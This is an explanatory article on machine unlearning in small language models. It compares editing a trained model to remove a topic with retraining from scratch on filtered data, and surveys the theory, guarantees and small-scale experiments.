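# Removing Topics from Small Language Models: Unlearning Compared with Retraining from Scratch

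## What it means to remove a topic from a language model

Machine unlearning is the part of machine learning that deals with removing something from a trained model, such as one person's records, a novel, or a whole subject like virology. A developer who wants to remove a subject from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has two broad options. One is to edit the finished model until it no longer shows the knowledge. The other is to discard the model and train a new one on text that leaves the subject out. Editing takes much less computation, but its result is hard to judge. Retraining produces a model whose training text contained nothing on the subject, or at least nothing that anyone managed to find. Small models take little enough computation to train that researchers can do both and compare the results.

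Machine unlearning grew out of privacy law. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), experts began proposing it around 2016 as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection regulation. Concerns about copyright and safety came later. The safety problem is that the same knowledge often has both good and bad uses. For example, some of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also needed to make a weapon.

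### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. It computes the probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions using numbers called parameters, or weights. A small model has tens of millions of parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

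Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicted the word that actually came next in a text. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023), which introduced a collection of very simple children's stories for training very small models, contains the unfinished sentence "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for". Suppose the next word in the training text is "food", and the model gives it a probability of 0.05. The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. If further training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. At a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

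Researchers average this number over all the tokens in text kept out of training. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories. Its average loss was 1.47 on new stories that mention trees or forests, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.23 for the correct next token.

To train a model, a program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, and works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter were increased slightly. These slopes make up the gradient. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss and repeats this with the next batch. Cloud and colleagues used 400,000 stories in batches of 80, which makes 5,000 updates. By the end, nearly every parameter is a random starting value plus thousands of tiny corrections, some from stories about trees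 and most from stories about something else, so nobody can remove the topic of trees by deleting one part of the model. Bogen and colleagues contrast this with a database, where an entry sits in one place and an administrator can remove it.

Fine-tuning is training that starts from a trained model instead of from random numbers, usually on a small amount of chosen text. Many methods for editing a topic out of a model are fine-tuning with a changed goal, such as raising the loss on text about the topic instead of lowering it. Ordinary fine-tuning on text about the topic is also the simplest way to restore the knowledge.

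### Two sets of text and three models

The forget set is the text that represents the topic to be removed, and the retain set is the text that represents everything the model should still handle well. Cloud and colleagues put every story containing the word "tree", "forest" or "woodland" (or a plural of these) into the forget set, which made up a fifth of their training data, and put all other stories into the retain set. They trained the original model on all the stories. The retrained model, which researchers also call the oracle, the gold standard or the data-filtered model, starts again from random parameters and trains only on the retain set. Post-hoc unlearning changes the original model's weights so that it no longer shows knowledge of the topic, and the result is called the edited model.

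Cloud and colleagues print samples from the original model and a retrained one, both given the opening "Once upon a time, there was a big oak tree." The original model wrote about children in a park who build a swing near the oak. The retrained model continued, "He was very shiny and bright, and his name was Bob." Bob then goes to the store to buy thread. The grammar is fine and the story is mostly coherent, but the oak has become a person. Given an opening about a kind girl named Lily, both models wrote ordinary stories.

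When a topic comes up that a model never trained on, the model guesses from whatever else it has learned, rather than refusing or falling silent. Its forget loss (the average loss on held-out text from the forget set) is higher than the original model's, but still limited, because most of the words in a story about a forest are words like "the", "and" and "happy". The edited model's forget loss should therefore be close to that of the retrained model. A lower loss suggests that knowledge of the topic remains, while a much higher one means that the editing has caused behaviour that ignorance of the topic wouldn't, such as gibberish whenever a tree appears. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about tests that score a model's answers: a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for forgetting, but behaves quite unlike a model that never had the data. On the retain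 set, a lower loss is always better.

### Two aims that share a name

"Unlearning" can mean deleting the influence of particular documents, or removing a capability, whatever text it came from. Yoon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical company that trained its model on worked mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and now has to unlearn them. If the aim is to delete those documents' influence, the model may keep the mathematical skill it would have had without them, which may be a lot, since textbooks and web pages also contain mathematics. If the aim is to remove the skill, unlearning has failed as long as the model still solves the problems.

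Conversely, a model can stop answering questions about a set of documents while those documents still influence the rest of its behaviour. In the mathematical example, it might refuse the exact problems in the unauthorised collection but solve thousands of similar ones using methods it learned from that collection.

Researchers disagree about what "machine unlearning" should mean. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for the deletion of precisely specified data, judged against retraining, and to call the rest by other names, such as suppression or editing. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, think the field should focus on requests to remove knowledge described in words. Regulators, business customers and product teams can make only this kind of request because they have no access to a large model's training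 data. Tan and Gong concede that removing knowledge has no reference model, whereas deleting data can be judged against a retrained model.

That drawback seems hard to avoid for a large commercial model, but it is much smaller for a small model when the researchers have its entire training set. If they can mark all the text on a topic, deleting those documents is nearly equivalent to removing the capability, and one retrained model can serve as the reference for both. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They aim to remove capabilities, but they define their oracle model as one trained on data with everything directly related to the capability filtered out.

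A model retrained without certain texts can still produce nearly the same content, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model might produce a particular phone number even after being retrained without it, since its training data contains many other phone numbers. Deleting every text on a topic therefore removes only what the model can't piece together from the remaining texts.

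### Why a topic is harder to delimit than a list of documents

The difficult part of removing a topic is marking all the text about it. A computer can check whether a text is on a list of documents, but a topic doesn't come with such a list.

Removing a topic from a model's training data is difficult because stories about other subjects can also contain information about it. In a story written by one of Eldan and Li's small models, a girl named Lily is decorating her room in an ancient house when she hears a thunderclap. Her family goes outside, sees a big storm coming and hides under a big tree until the sun comes out. The story is about thunder, but it also contains the information that trees can be big, that they stand outdoors and that people can shelter under them. Someone who discards the story to remove forests and trees from a model also loses some information about thunder, family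 life and grammar. Keeping it leaves a little knowledge of trees in the training data, and thousands of such stories might add up to a fair amount.

A keyword rule draws an arbitrary line between stories that are about a topic and stories that aren't. Under Cloud and colleagues' rule, a single "tree" puts the whole story in the forget set. The rule also errs in the other direction, since a story in which a squirrel stores acorns in an old oak stays in the retain set if it contains none of the listed words.

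Removing the stories about trees also removes material about birds, a topic the model is supposed to retain. In their word counts, "bird" occurs 73.1 times per 10,000 tokens in the forget set and 18.7 times in the retain set. The forget set holds a fifth of the stories, so if stories in the two sets are about equally long, it contains roughly half of all mentions of birds. This kind of overlap, where a model needs some of the same material for the removed topic and for retained ones, is usually called entanglement.

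Real subjects are harder to delimit. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) contrast a request to remove one statement, such as "Ron is 16 years old", with a request to remove the Harry Potter universe. One can search the training text for the single statement, although the search will miss some paraphrases. There is no complete list of statements about the Harry Potter universe to search for. Yoon and colleagues ask whether "forget Stephen King" would cover his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the films based on them. Someone has to choose what to include, and the choice depends on the purpose of the removal.

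When the training set is too large for people to read, developers use a classifier, a second program that labels each text, to decide what to remove. Researchers call the classifier's mistakes label noise, and the main form is text on the topic that it fails to mark. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents. Only 44% of what it flags is relevant, however, and using it means discarding more than 8% of the training data. A filter that flagged less text would keep more of the harmless biology, but also more of the hazardous kind.

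All of this affects the retrained model as much as the edited one. Two teams with different keyword lists would train different models, and each team could reasonably claim that its own shows what the model would be like without the topic of forests.

### Why retraining is the comparison, and why the models are small

Even so, only retraining guarantees that a document had no effect on the parameters, because the model never trained on it. This guarantee doesn't depend on understanding how the model works internally. After an edit, one can only test the model from outside, and the tests may miss some of what remains.

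The obstacle to retraining from scratch is its cost. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that training Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, took about 1.7 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or some 194 years on a single chip. Each new removal request would also require another round of retraining. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note that a developer who wants to offer models with different subjects missing has to train each one separately, which they call prohibitively costly for the largest models. Outside researchers usually cannot retrain a model even if they have the money, because they lack the original training text. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), an overview of the field, identifies problems on which nobody can properly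 evaluate unlearning because retraining the models is impractical.

Small models avoid this problem. Eldan and Li report that training on their stories typically takes less than a day on a single graphics processor. Studies that train both kinds of model mostly use between about 25 million and 1 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues used 28 million, Lee and colleagues 100 million, Shilov and colleagues 64 million and 254 million, and Roland and colleagues 26 million and 800 million in their main experiments. At the lower end, researchers can also repeat the whole experiment. Cloud and colleagues trained at least five models for each setting, which helps distinguish the effect of a method from chance variation due to random starting values.

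A small model is useful for studying topic removal only if it can learn enough for there to be something to remove. Eldan and Li showed that small models can do this if the training text is simple. They had several models complete "Alice was so tired when she got back home so she went". A model of 2.5 million parameters trained on their stories continued with "to bed". GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model six hundred times larger and trained on general web text, continued with "outside".

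### What the comparison has to settle

Researchers can test removal by comparing how the edited and retrained models behave, on the topic and on everything else, but the result depends on how they choose their text. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) find in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that reported results vary with how researchers construct the target, which data they retain, and whether they test for the knowledge coming back.

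That last test matters because two models can give the same answers now but respond very differently to further training. Roland and colleagues describe a known weakness of post-hoc unlearning, which is that fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly restore what the edit removed. A retrained model will also learn about forests if it is trained on enough stories about them. The test should therefore compare how much further training each model needs before the topic returns. If the edited model needs far less than the retrained one, it probably still contained the knowledge after the edit.

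Both methods have drawbacks besides computing time. Editing can damage abilities that the developer wanted to keep. Retraining without a topic requires judging every document in the training set, whereas the standard editing methods that Lee and colleagues tried needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data.

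## What theory can guarantee

Retraining from scratch guarantees that the deleted text had no effect on the weights. Computer scientists have looked for procedures that take less compute and offer the same guarantee or a slightly weaker one. To prove such a guarantee, they must first define precisely what it means for an edited model to be as good as a retrained one.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

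Requiring the unlearned and retrained models to have the same weights would be useless, because even two retrained models differ. Training starts from random numbers and takes the text in random order, so a different random seed (the number that fixes these choices) leads to different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, add that processors working in parallel may finish in an unpredictable order, which also changes the result. One can instead compare the two procedures by running each many times and seeing how often each possible model comes out.

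Let D be the training set, F the forget set and D∖F the remaining text. Retraining from scratch produces a random model, Train(D∖F), with a probability distribution over possible weights. An editing procedure takes the original model and the forget set and produces another random model, Edit(Train(D), F). Exact unlearning means that these two random models have the same distribution for every D and F. No test of a finished model could then do better than chance at identifying which procedure produced it.

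Exact unlearning is rarely achievable for large models, so most theoretical work uses an approximate version. It comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish results computed from people's data while revealing little about any one person. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual form. An editing procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

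Pr[Train(D∖F) is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Edit(Train(D), F) is in R] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two procedures swapped.

For example, R could be the set of all models that give "oak" a probability above 0.1 after "there was a big". Suppose retraining produces such a model in 20% of runs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, editing must produce such a model in 18.1% to 22.1% of runs. With ε = 3 and δ still 0, any rate from 1% to 96% is allowed, so the guarantee is weak unless ε is small. δ allows a small extra difference, and setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning again.

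One way to meet the approximate definition is to limit every document's influence during the original training. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model trained with differential privacy satisfies the definition for the deletion of one document without any editing. But for k documents, the standard bound grows from ε to kε. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment with stories about trees, the forget set held about 80,000 stories. Even if ε were 0.01 for a single story, it would be 800 for all of them, and a factor of e^800 is too large to rule anything out. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this approach even for single documents, because some influence always remains, and a model on which no document had any influence couldn't learn.

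### Retraining only part of the system

Bourtoule and colleagues get an exact guarantee by arranging the original training so that a deletion affects only a small part of it. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Split the training set at random into S shards, with each document in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange between the models. Divide the shard into R slices, train on the first slice, save the weights, add the second slice, train further, save again, and so on.
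3. To make a prediction, run all S models and take a majority vote, or average their probabilities.
4. To delete a document, find its slice, go back to the weights saved just before that slice came in, and retrain that one model from there without the document.

The other models never trained on the document, so they can stay as they are. The result is what SISA training would have produced had the document never been in the data. (It isn't what ordinary training of one large model would have produced, which matters below.)

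If 400,000 stories are split into 20 shards of 20,000 each, deleting one story means retraining on 19,999 stories instead of 399,999, ignoring slices. Slices reduce this by up to another third on average, since the story is sometimes in a late slice. Bourtoule and colleagues show that deleting K stories together from a training set of N stories in S shards means retraining on an expected N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K stories. The factor 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K is the expected share of shards that contain at least one deleted story.

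| Stories deleted | Retraining with 20 shards | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,999 | 399,999 |
| 10 | 160,495 | 399,990 |
| 60 | 381,512 | 399,940 |
| 80,000 | 320,000 | 320,000 |

The last row shows a forget set the size of Cloud and colleagues'. Every shard contains thousands of stories about trees, so all 20 models have to be retrained from scratch and sharding saves nothing. Sharding is hardly more useful for a rare topic. If only 100 stories mention it, the chance that at least one shard contains none of them is about 11%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding no longer helped once the number of deletions exceeded three times the number of shards.

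A developer who knew the topic in advance could put all the stories about trees in one shard and later drop that shard's model from the vote. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly propose small shards for the data of people who are likely to ask for deletion. But the developer has to guess the topic before training, and any unmarked story about trees in another shard still affects the system. Shilov and colleagues apply a related idea within a single network by confining a topic to designated parameters.

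SISA also reduces accuracy, because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards, accuracy on simple tasks such as reading house numbers fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the share of photographs for which the right category was among the top five answers fell by an average of 16 percentage points. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting their votes reduced that drop to about 12 points. Predicting the next token looks more like classifying ImageNet photographs than reading house numbers, because a language model chooses from a vocabulary of thousands of tokens.

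Majority voting is also designed for classification, so *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace it for other tasks. For data generation, it pooled the samples from all the models. For text, one could average the next-token probabilities, but in the example each of the 20 models would have learned English from only 20,000 stories. Bogen and colleagues note that the method can't be applied to a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, because it has to shape training from the start.

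### A provable edit for a very simple language model

In *Provable Unlearning in Topic Modeling and Downstream Tasks*, Wei, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove that they can delete documents from a trained topic model without retraining any part of it from scratch. Topic models treat a document as a bag of words, which means they use how often each word occurs and ignore the order. A "topic" here is a list of word probabilities that the training algorithm finds by itself, not the subject matter being removed.

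A topic model assumes that each document mixes r topics, each of which assigns a probability to each of the n words in the vocabulary. These probabilities form a table, A, with a row for each word and a column for each topic. A second table, R, describes how the topics occur together. The algorithm first counts how often each pair of words appears in the same document. It then looks for anchor words, which occur in only one topic. For example, "acorn" might be the anchor of a topic about forests. Next, it describes every word as a mixture of the anchors, choosing the mixture that best fits the counts. "Bird" might be 40% forest and 60% something else. Finally, it rescales these mixtures to get A, and uses A and the counts to calculate R.

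To delete a set of documents, Wei and colleagues subtract those documents' word pairs from the counts and keep the same anchor words. They then correct each word's mixture with one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the error to get close to its new minimum. Finally, they recompute A and R from the corrected mixtures and add random noise to both.

The guarantee comes from the noise. The edited A is close but not equal to the retrained one, and Wei and colleagues prove an upper limit, Δ, on the distance between them. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of (Δ/ε)·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) hides the difference well enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning, provided noise is also added to the retrained model. The extra computation doesn't grow with the size of the original training set.

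Deleting more documents requires more noise, and too much noise ruins the model. Wei and colleagues therefore define a deletion capacity: the number of documents one can delete while the guarantee holds and the expected error stays within 0.01 of the lowest possible, even if an adversary picks the documents. For a training set of m documents they prove that the capacity is at least

c · m / (r²√(rn)),

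where c depends on ε, δ and the kind of text. With 10 topics and 10,000 words, the denominator is about 31,600. If c were 1, a million documents would allow about 32 deletions. This is a proven minimum, and the true capacity may be much higher.

However, the theorem does not cover removing a whole subject. The proof applies to deleting less than a thousandth of the documents, a limit Wei and colleagues chose so that the anchor words would probably stay the same. Deleting everything about forests would also delete the anchor word "acorn".

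They also find that a topic model's training data becomes easier to unlearn once someone has adapted the model to a task. Suppose a developer wants to sort news articles into sports and politics. The developer trains a short list of numbers, w, with one number per topic, and classifies articles with the product Aw. The capacity is now at least c′ · mq / (r√(rn)), where q is the share of the text that belongs to the rarest topic the task uses. Constants aside, that is qr times the earlier figure. If there are 10 topics, and sports and politics each make up a fifth of the text, the guarantee covers twice as many documents. The figure is higher because errors in topics that the classifier ignores do no harm.

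This edit changes w but not A, so the guarantee applies only if the developer releases the combined product. If the developer releases A separately, they have to edit A as well, and the advantage is gone. Wei and colleagues call this a promising path for large models, though cleaning a sports classifier is a much narrower task than cleaning a model that writes text on any subject.

Little of the proof carries over to a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer predicts each token from the order of the tokens before it, which Wei and colleagues name as the main thing their models can't capture. It also has no anchor words from which to calculate the rest of the model. In the topic model, the error for each word is a bowl-shaped function of r numbers, so a Newton step moves toward its minimum. A transformer's loss has many minima, and a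 step based on the curvature near the original model may not lead to the one retraining would have reached. Computing the full curvature is also impractical, because for Cloud and colleagues' 28-million-parameter model it would fill a table with about 800 trillion entries. Without a useful limit on the distance to the retrained model, nobody knows how much noise to add.

Wei and colleagues cite three methods from 2024 with proofs for models whose loss isn't bowl-shaped, but the proofs don't give a deletion capacity. Without one, a useless model could satisfy the definition.

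### Why inspecting the weights proves nothing

Even if an unlearning procedure is proven to work, we still need evidence that someone followed it. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) consider a company that leaves its model unchanged but wants to convince an inspector that it has unlearned some data. They argue that the inspector can't detect this from the weights, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

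Each training update uses the average gradient of a batch, so different batches can produce the same update. In a model with one parameter, for example, two stories with gradients of 3 and −1 have an average gradient of 1, and so do two stories with gradients of 0.5 and 1.5. A company can therefore go through its training record and, wherever a batch contains an unwanted document, look for a batch without it that produces nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They draw many batches at random and keep the best match, and they report that this works for standard models and datasets.

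The company can then present a complete training log in which the document never appears. An inspector would check the log by repeating each step and seeing whether the result lies within a small tolerance of the next saved weights. Some tolerance is necessary because different hardware gives slightly different results. The forged log passes this check, so the inspector can't establish from the weights, or even from a full record of how they changed, that the model never trained on the document.

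Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, so an outsider has to verify that the company ran it, perhaps with verifiable computation, which lets one party prove to another that it ran a given program. They say this invalidates approaches that define success as closeness to a retrained model's weights. Their argument seems less damaging to the definitions given earlier, which already compare procedures. Bourtoule and colleagues had already noted that models trained on different data may have the same parameters. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also says that definitions based on retraining generally can't be audited, and proposes a statistical criterion for a model's outputs instead.

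Researchers who train both small models themselves know which text went into each, so they don't need to detect false claims about the training data. Forging is probably also harder for a whole topic than for one document, because the replacement batch has to match the update in every parameter, and few stories without trees would teach a model what usually follows "oak". But the researchers still can't treat similar weights as evidence that an edit worked.

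### What a model can infer from the remaining text

All these guarantees concern the influence of particular documents. Bogen and colleagues argue that this is often the wrong target, because people who ask for unlearning usually care about what the model can produce. They put "gold standard" in quotation marks when writing about retraining, since a retrained model can still infer things from the remaining text.

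In one example, a developer retrains a model without a certain person's records but keeps those of similar people. When a user gives the model the person's address and demographic details, it correctly infers something about the person's health. In another example, an image model trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse can still draw him because he appears in personal photographs in its training data.

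These are different problems. The photographs did show Mickey Mouse, so the forget set was incomplete, and a better search would have helped. In the health example, a better search would not help, and the only remaining option is to delete the other people's records too. Bogen and colleagues describe the same dilemma for Spiderman. A developer could remove everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, which might work but would also remove much that nobody wanted to lose.

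Yoon and colleagues reply that none of this counts against retraining as the standard for deleting data. If the information is also in text the developer is allowed to use, the retrained model should be able to answer, and so should a correctly edited one. A developer who still wants the model not to answer is making a policy choice and should test for that separately. This argument is convincing for copyright or privacy requests about specified documents. It helps less with weapons risks, because a recipe a model has pieced together from permitted chemistry texts is as dangerous as one it has memorised.

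*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that capabilities are hard to define, hard to remove without side effects and hard to trace to particular data, and argues for controlling who can use them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still treats filtering the data before training as the most intuitive way to keep a model from acquiring a capability. Filtering can be worth doing without a guarantee if the model can infer much less from the remaining texts than it would have learned from the deleted ones. That difference has to be measured in experiments.

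Triantafillou and colleagues offer another answer, which distinguishes deleting documents from removing a capability. "Untraining" removes the influence of the documents on a list. "Unlearning", in their narrower sense, treats the list as a sample of a concept and aims for a model that never trained on any example of it. The two can change a model by very different amounts. They measure how strongly a model has memorised an example by the probability of a correct prediction with the example in the training set, minus the probability without it. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because a model would not predict that label without training on that example. An ordinary story about an oak would score close to zero, because thousands of other stories contain the same information. Untraining that one story should therefore leave the model almost unchanged, while unlearning oaks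 should change it a lot.

Methods built for untraining can fail badly when the forget set doesn't contain every example of the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods failed when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples in the data. They concede that some abilities have no natural set of examples. An image model can learn to detect edges from almost any photograph, so leaving out a particular set of photographs wouldn't show what the model would be like without that ability.

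## Small experiments in which both models are trained

Researchers can prove little about transformers, so to learn how an edited model differs from a retrained one, they have to train both and compare them. Most use very simple text or a sharply bounded topic, because the comparison is only useful if they know what they removed. Their designs differ in how they mark the topic and in what text replaces it in the retrained model's training data.

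### Children's stories

TinyStories is the simplest of these datasets. Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Each prompt asked the model to include a few randomly chosen words, which makes the stories varied and sometimes odd. Cloud and colleagues print one in which a storm breaks a weird tree with red cherries, and a kind man repairs it with wood and a rope.

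Their retrained model makes one pass over the 80% of their stories that contain none of the tree keywords. In some runs they hide the labels of part of the forget set. Those stories then count as retain stories during training, so the "retrained" model is trained on some stories about trees. The test stories always keep their correct labels.

SimpleStories is a later dataset of about 2 million children's stories, also written by a language model. Each story is labelled with one of 48 topic categories, so no keyword rule is needed. Roland and colleagues chose the first four categories in alphabetical order as the topics to remove: "A Deadline or Time Limit", "Alien Encounters", "Bygone Eras" and "Cultural Traditions". Choosing alphabetically avoids any suspicion that they picked easy topics. If the categories are equally common, these four make up about 8% of the stories.

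They retrained five models from scratch, each with 26 million parameters. One was trained only on the 44 remaining categories. Each of the others was also trained on one of the four topics, so the model that keeps "Alien Encounters" has no training data on deadlines, bygone eras or cultural traditions. They repeated every run with three random seeds. The network has eight layers, as in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, but a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens instead of 50,257.

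Not all the categories are subjects in the usual sense. "Alien Encounters" is fairly concrete. In one story, a farmer called Samuel hears a whirring sound before dawn, finds a spaceship on his land and helps two visitors look for their lost star. A deadline, however, is a kind of plot, and it could also appear in a story from another category, such as one about a baking contest. A model retrained without the deadline category will therefore probably still have read about running out of time.

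### Languages and arithmetic

Text is much easier to label by language than by subject. Shilov and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to translate TinyStories into Spanish. They then trained a 64-million-parameter model for one pass over 1.2 billion tokens of English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They report that a fifth of the Spanish text is 144 million tokens, which implies about 720 million Spanish tokens in all, or 60% of the training data.

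They train models with no filter, with a perfect filter, and with a filter that misses a chosen share of the Spanish. Because they know the language of every story, they can add labelling errors at any rate they choose. If they leave 1% of the Spanish unmarked, the filtered data still contains about 7 million tokens of it.

Every Spanish story is a translation of an English one, so removing Spanish takes away the language but hardly any content. The events of the stories are all still available to the model in English.

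Lee and colleagues instead train a 100-million-parameter model on web pages, with 1 billion tokens of English from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, and 1 billion tokens of Korean from its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2. For the retrained model, they use only the English half. The Korean pages aren't translations of the English ones, so removing them probably also removes some facts, such as details about Korean towns that no English page in the collection mentions.

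A second experiment removes a skill. The original model trains for 1,000 steps (updates of the weights) on addition and subtraction problems, multiplication and division problems, and ordinary English text. Each arithmetic set has half a million questions, some written as equations and some as word problems. The multiplication and division problems are the forget set. The retrained model also trains for 1,000 steps, with more English text in place of the forget set.

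The test problems are new, so a model has to calculate the answers rather than recall them. This makes the experiment closer to removing a capability than the other small experiments are. The program that generates the questions can also correctly label each one with the operation it needs. However, the skills overlap, because multiplication is repeated addition and the word problems for both need the same English.

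### Encyclopaedia articles and web pages

Shilov and colleagues' second experiment uses realistic labels. They train a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and remove biology. Wikipedia's classification service scores each article on 64 topics, and they assign the article to its highest-scoring topic. Biology accounts for 3.7% of the tokens, or about 137 million.

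Giving each article a single topic guarantees some errors. An article about a naturalist may be labeled a biography but still describe the beetles she studied. Shilov and colleagues therefore retrain two models. For the first, they remove only the biology articles. For the second, they also remove medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, where most of the remaining biology is likely to be. The stricter filter removes more biology but also discards a lot of chemistry unrelated to living things.

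They test these models separately on biology, on the three neighbouring subjects and on general topics such as history, with 5,000 held-out articles per category. An average over everything outside biology could hide damage to chemistry.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove medicine from FineWeb-Edu and train models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They chose FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on biomedical questions after training on ordinary web text, so there would have been little medical knowledge to remove. They aim to keep biology, but the border between the two fields is debatable, and their multiple-choice tests count anatomy and virology as medicine.

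Classifiers mark the medical text by document or by token. Filtering by document removes the whole page, including a recipe next to a paragraph on diabetes. Filtering by token targets only the medical tokens, in one of two ways. The first keeps them in the text but excludes them from the loss, so the model uses them as context without learning to predict them. The second replaces them with a placeholder, which hides them from the model but leaves gaps in the sentences.

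A classifier gives text a score, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which text counts as medical. For models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford tried cut-offs that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. This produces a series of models retrained without "medicine", and those with the strictest filters must have lost much else too.

| Text | Model and training | Removed | How the topic was marked | What the retrained model reads |
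|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 28M parameters, 400,000 stories | Trees, forests and woodlands: 20% of the data | Keywords | The remaining stories |
| SimpleStories | 26M parameters, 2 million stories | Four of 48 categories: about 8% if they are equal in size | Categories supplied with the dataset | The other 44 categories, plus at most one of the four |
| English and Spanish TinyStories | 64M parameters, 1.2 billion tokens | Spanish: about 60% of tokens | Known language, with errors added on purpose | The English stories, plus any unmarked Spanish |
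| English Wikipedia | 254M parameters, 3.7 billion tokens | Biology: 3.7% of tokens | Wikipedia's topic classifier | The remaining articles, for the same number of steps |
| English and Korean web pages | 100M parameters, 2 billion tokens | Korean: 50% of tokens | Known language | The English half |
| Arithmetic and English web pages | 1,000 steps | Multiplication and division: half the arithmetic questions | Known operation | More English instead, for the same number of steps |
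| FineWeb-Edu | 61M to 1.8B parameters | Medicine: 3% to 50% of tokens, depending on the cut-off | Classifiers for documents or tokens | Text without the marked documents or tokens |

### Fewer tokens or other text in their place

Removing a topic leaves less training data. The retrained model can make one pass over the remaining text and stop earlier than the original did, or it can train for as many updates as the original, with other text replacing what was removed. This choice affects every comparison with the edited model.

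In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the original model trains on about 80,000 stories that mention trees and 320,000 that don't. One pass over only the stories without trees takes 4,000 updates instead of 5,000. To match the original's steps, the retrained model would have to train on 400,000 stories without trees, 25% more than the original did. In general, if the forget set is a share f of the training data, matching the steps multiplies the amount of retain text by 1/(1 − f). That is an increase of about 4% for Wikipedia without biology, and it would double the amount of English in the Korean experiment.

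Stories about trees also teach grammar, common names and how stories end, so a retrained model that stops training earlier learns these less well. It predicts all text a little worse, including text about trees. Part of its high forget loss then comes from the shorter training, and an edited model that matched that loss would have lost more than its knowledge of trees. The retrained model's retain loss is also higher, which makes it easier for the edited model to match.

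Matching the number of training steps creates the opposite problem, because the retrained model is trained on more retain text than the original was. On Wikipedia, both of Shilov and colleagues' filtered models had a lower loss on general topics than the original, which Shilov and colleagues attribute to the extra training on text other than biology. An edited model starts from the original, so it would have to improve on history and geography to match the filtered models. Someone who saw only the gap in retain loss might conclude that the edit had damaged the model.

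The formal definition doesn't settle whether to replace the removed documents with other text. It compares the edited model with Train(D∖F), but whoever writes the training program decides whether "Train" means one pass over the data or a fixed number of steps. A developer with a fixed computing budget would presumably replace the documents, since there is always more text to train on. Leaving them out without replacement seems more natural if the question is what the original model would have been like without them.

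The arithmetic experiment avoids much of the difficulty. Lee and colleagues replace the removed data with English text, so the retrained model trains for as long as the original and on the same amount of addition and subtraction. A difference in how well the two models add therefore can't be due to a shorter run or extra practice. The retrained model does train on more English than the original, which could help a little with word problems.

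For SimpleStories, Roland and colleagues report both a single pass over the data and the same number of steps for every method. A filtered dataset is smaller, so both can be true only if other stories replaced the removed ones. Whether removed text is replaced matters less when the topic is rare. In their larger experiments, four technical subjects together make up about 1% of the text, so a retrained model would be nearly the same either way.

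The choice also affects comparisons of computation. Retraining without Korean takes half the computation of the original run because the model reads half as many tokens. If Lee and colleagues had matched the number of steps, retraining would have taken twice as much computation, and any editing method would have looked twice as efficient by comparison.

### A weaker sense of "retrained"

Two widely used benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and MUSE, also compare edited models with "retrained" ones, but the retraining doesn't start from scratch. The researchers start with a language model that has already gone through pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They fine-tune one copy on the forget and retain sets together to get the original model, and another on the retain set alone to get the "retrained" model. Both copies therefore start with everything the model learned in pretraining.

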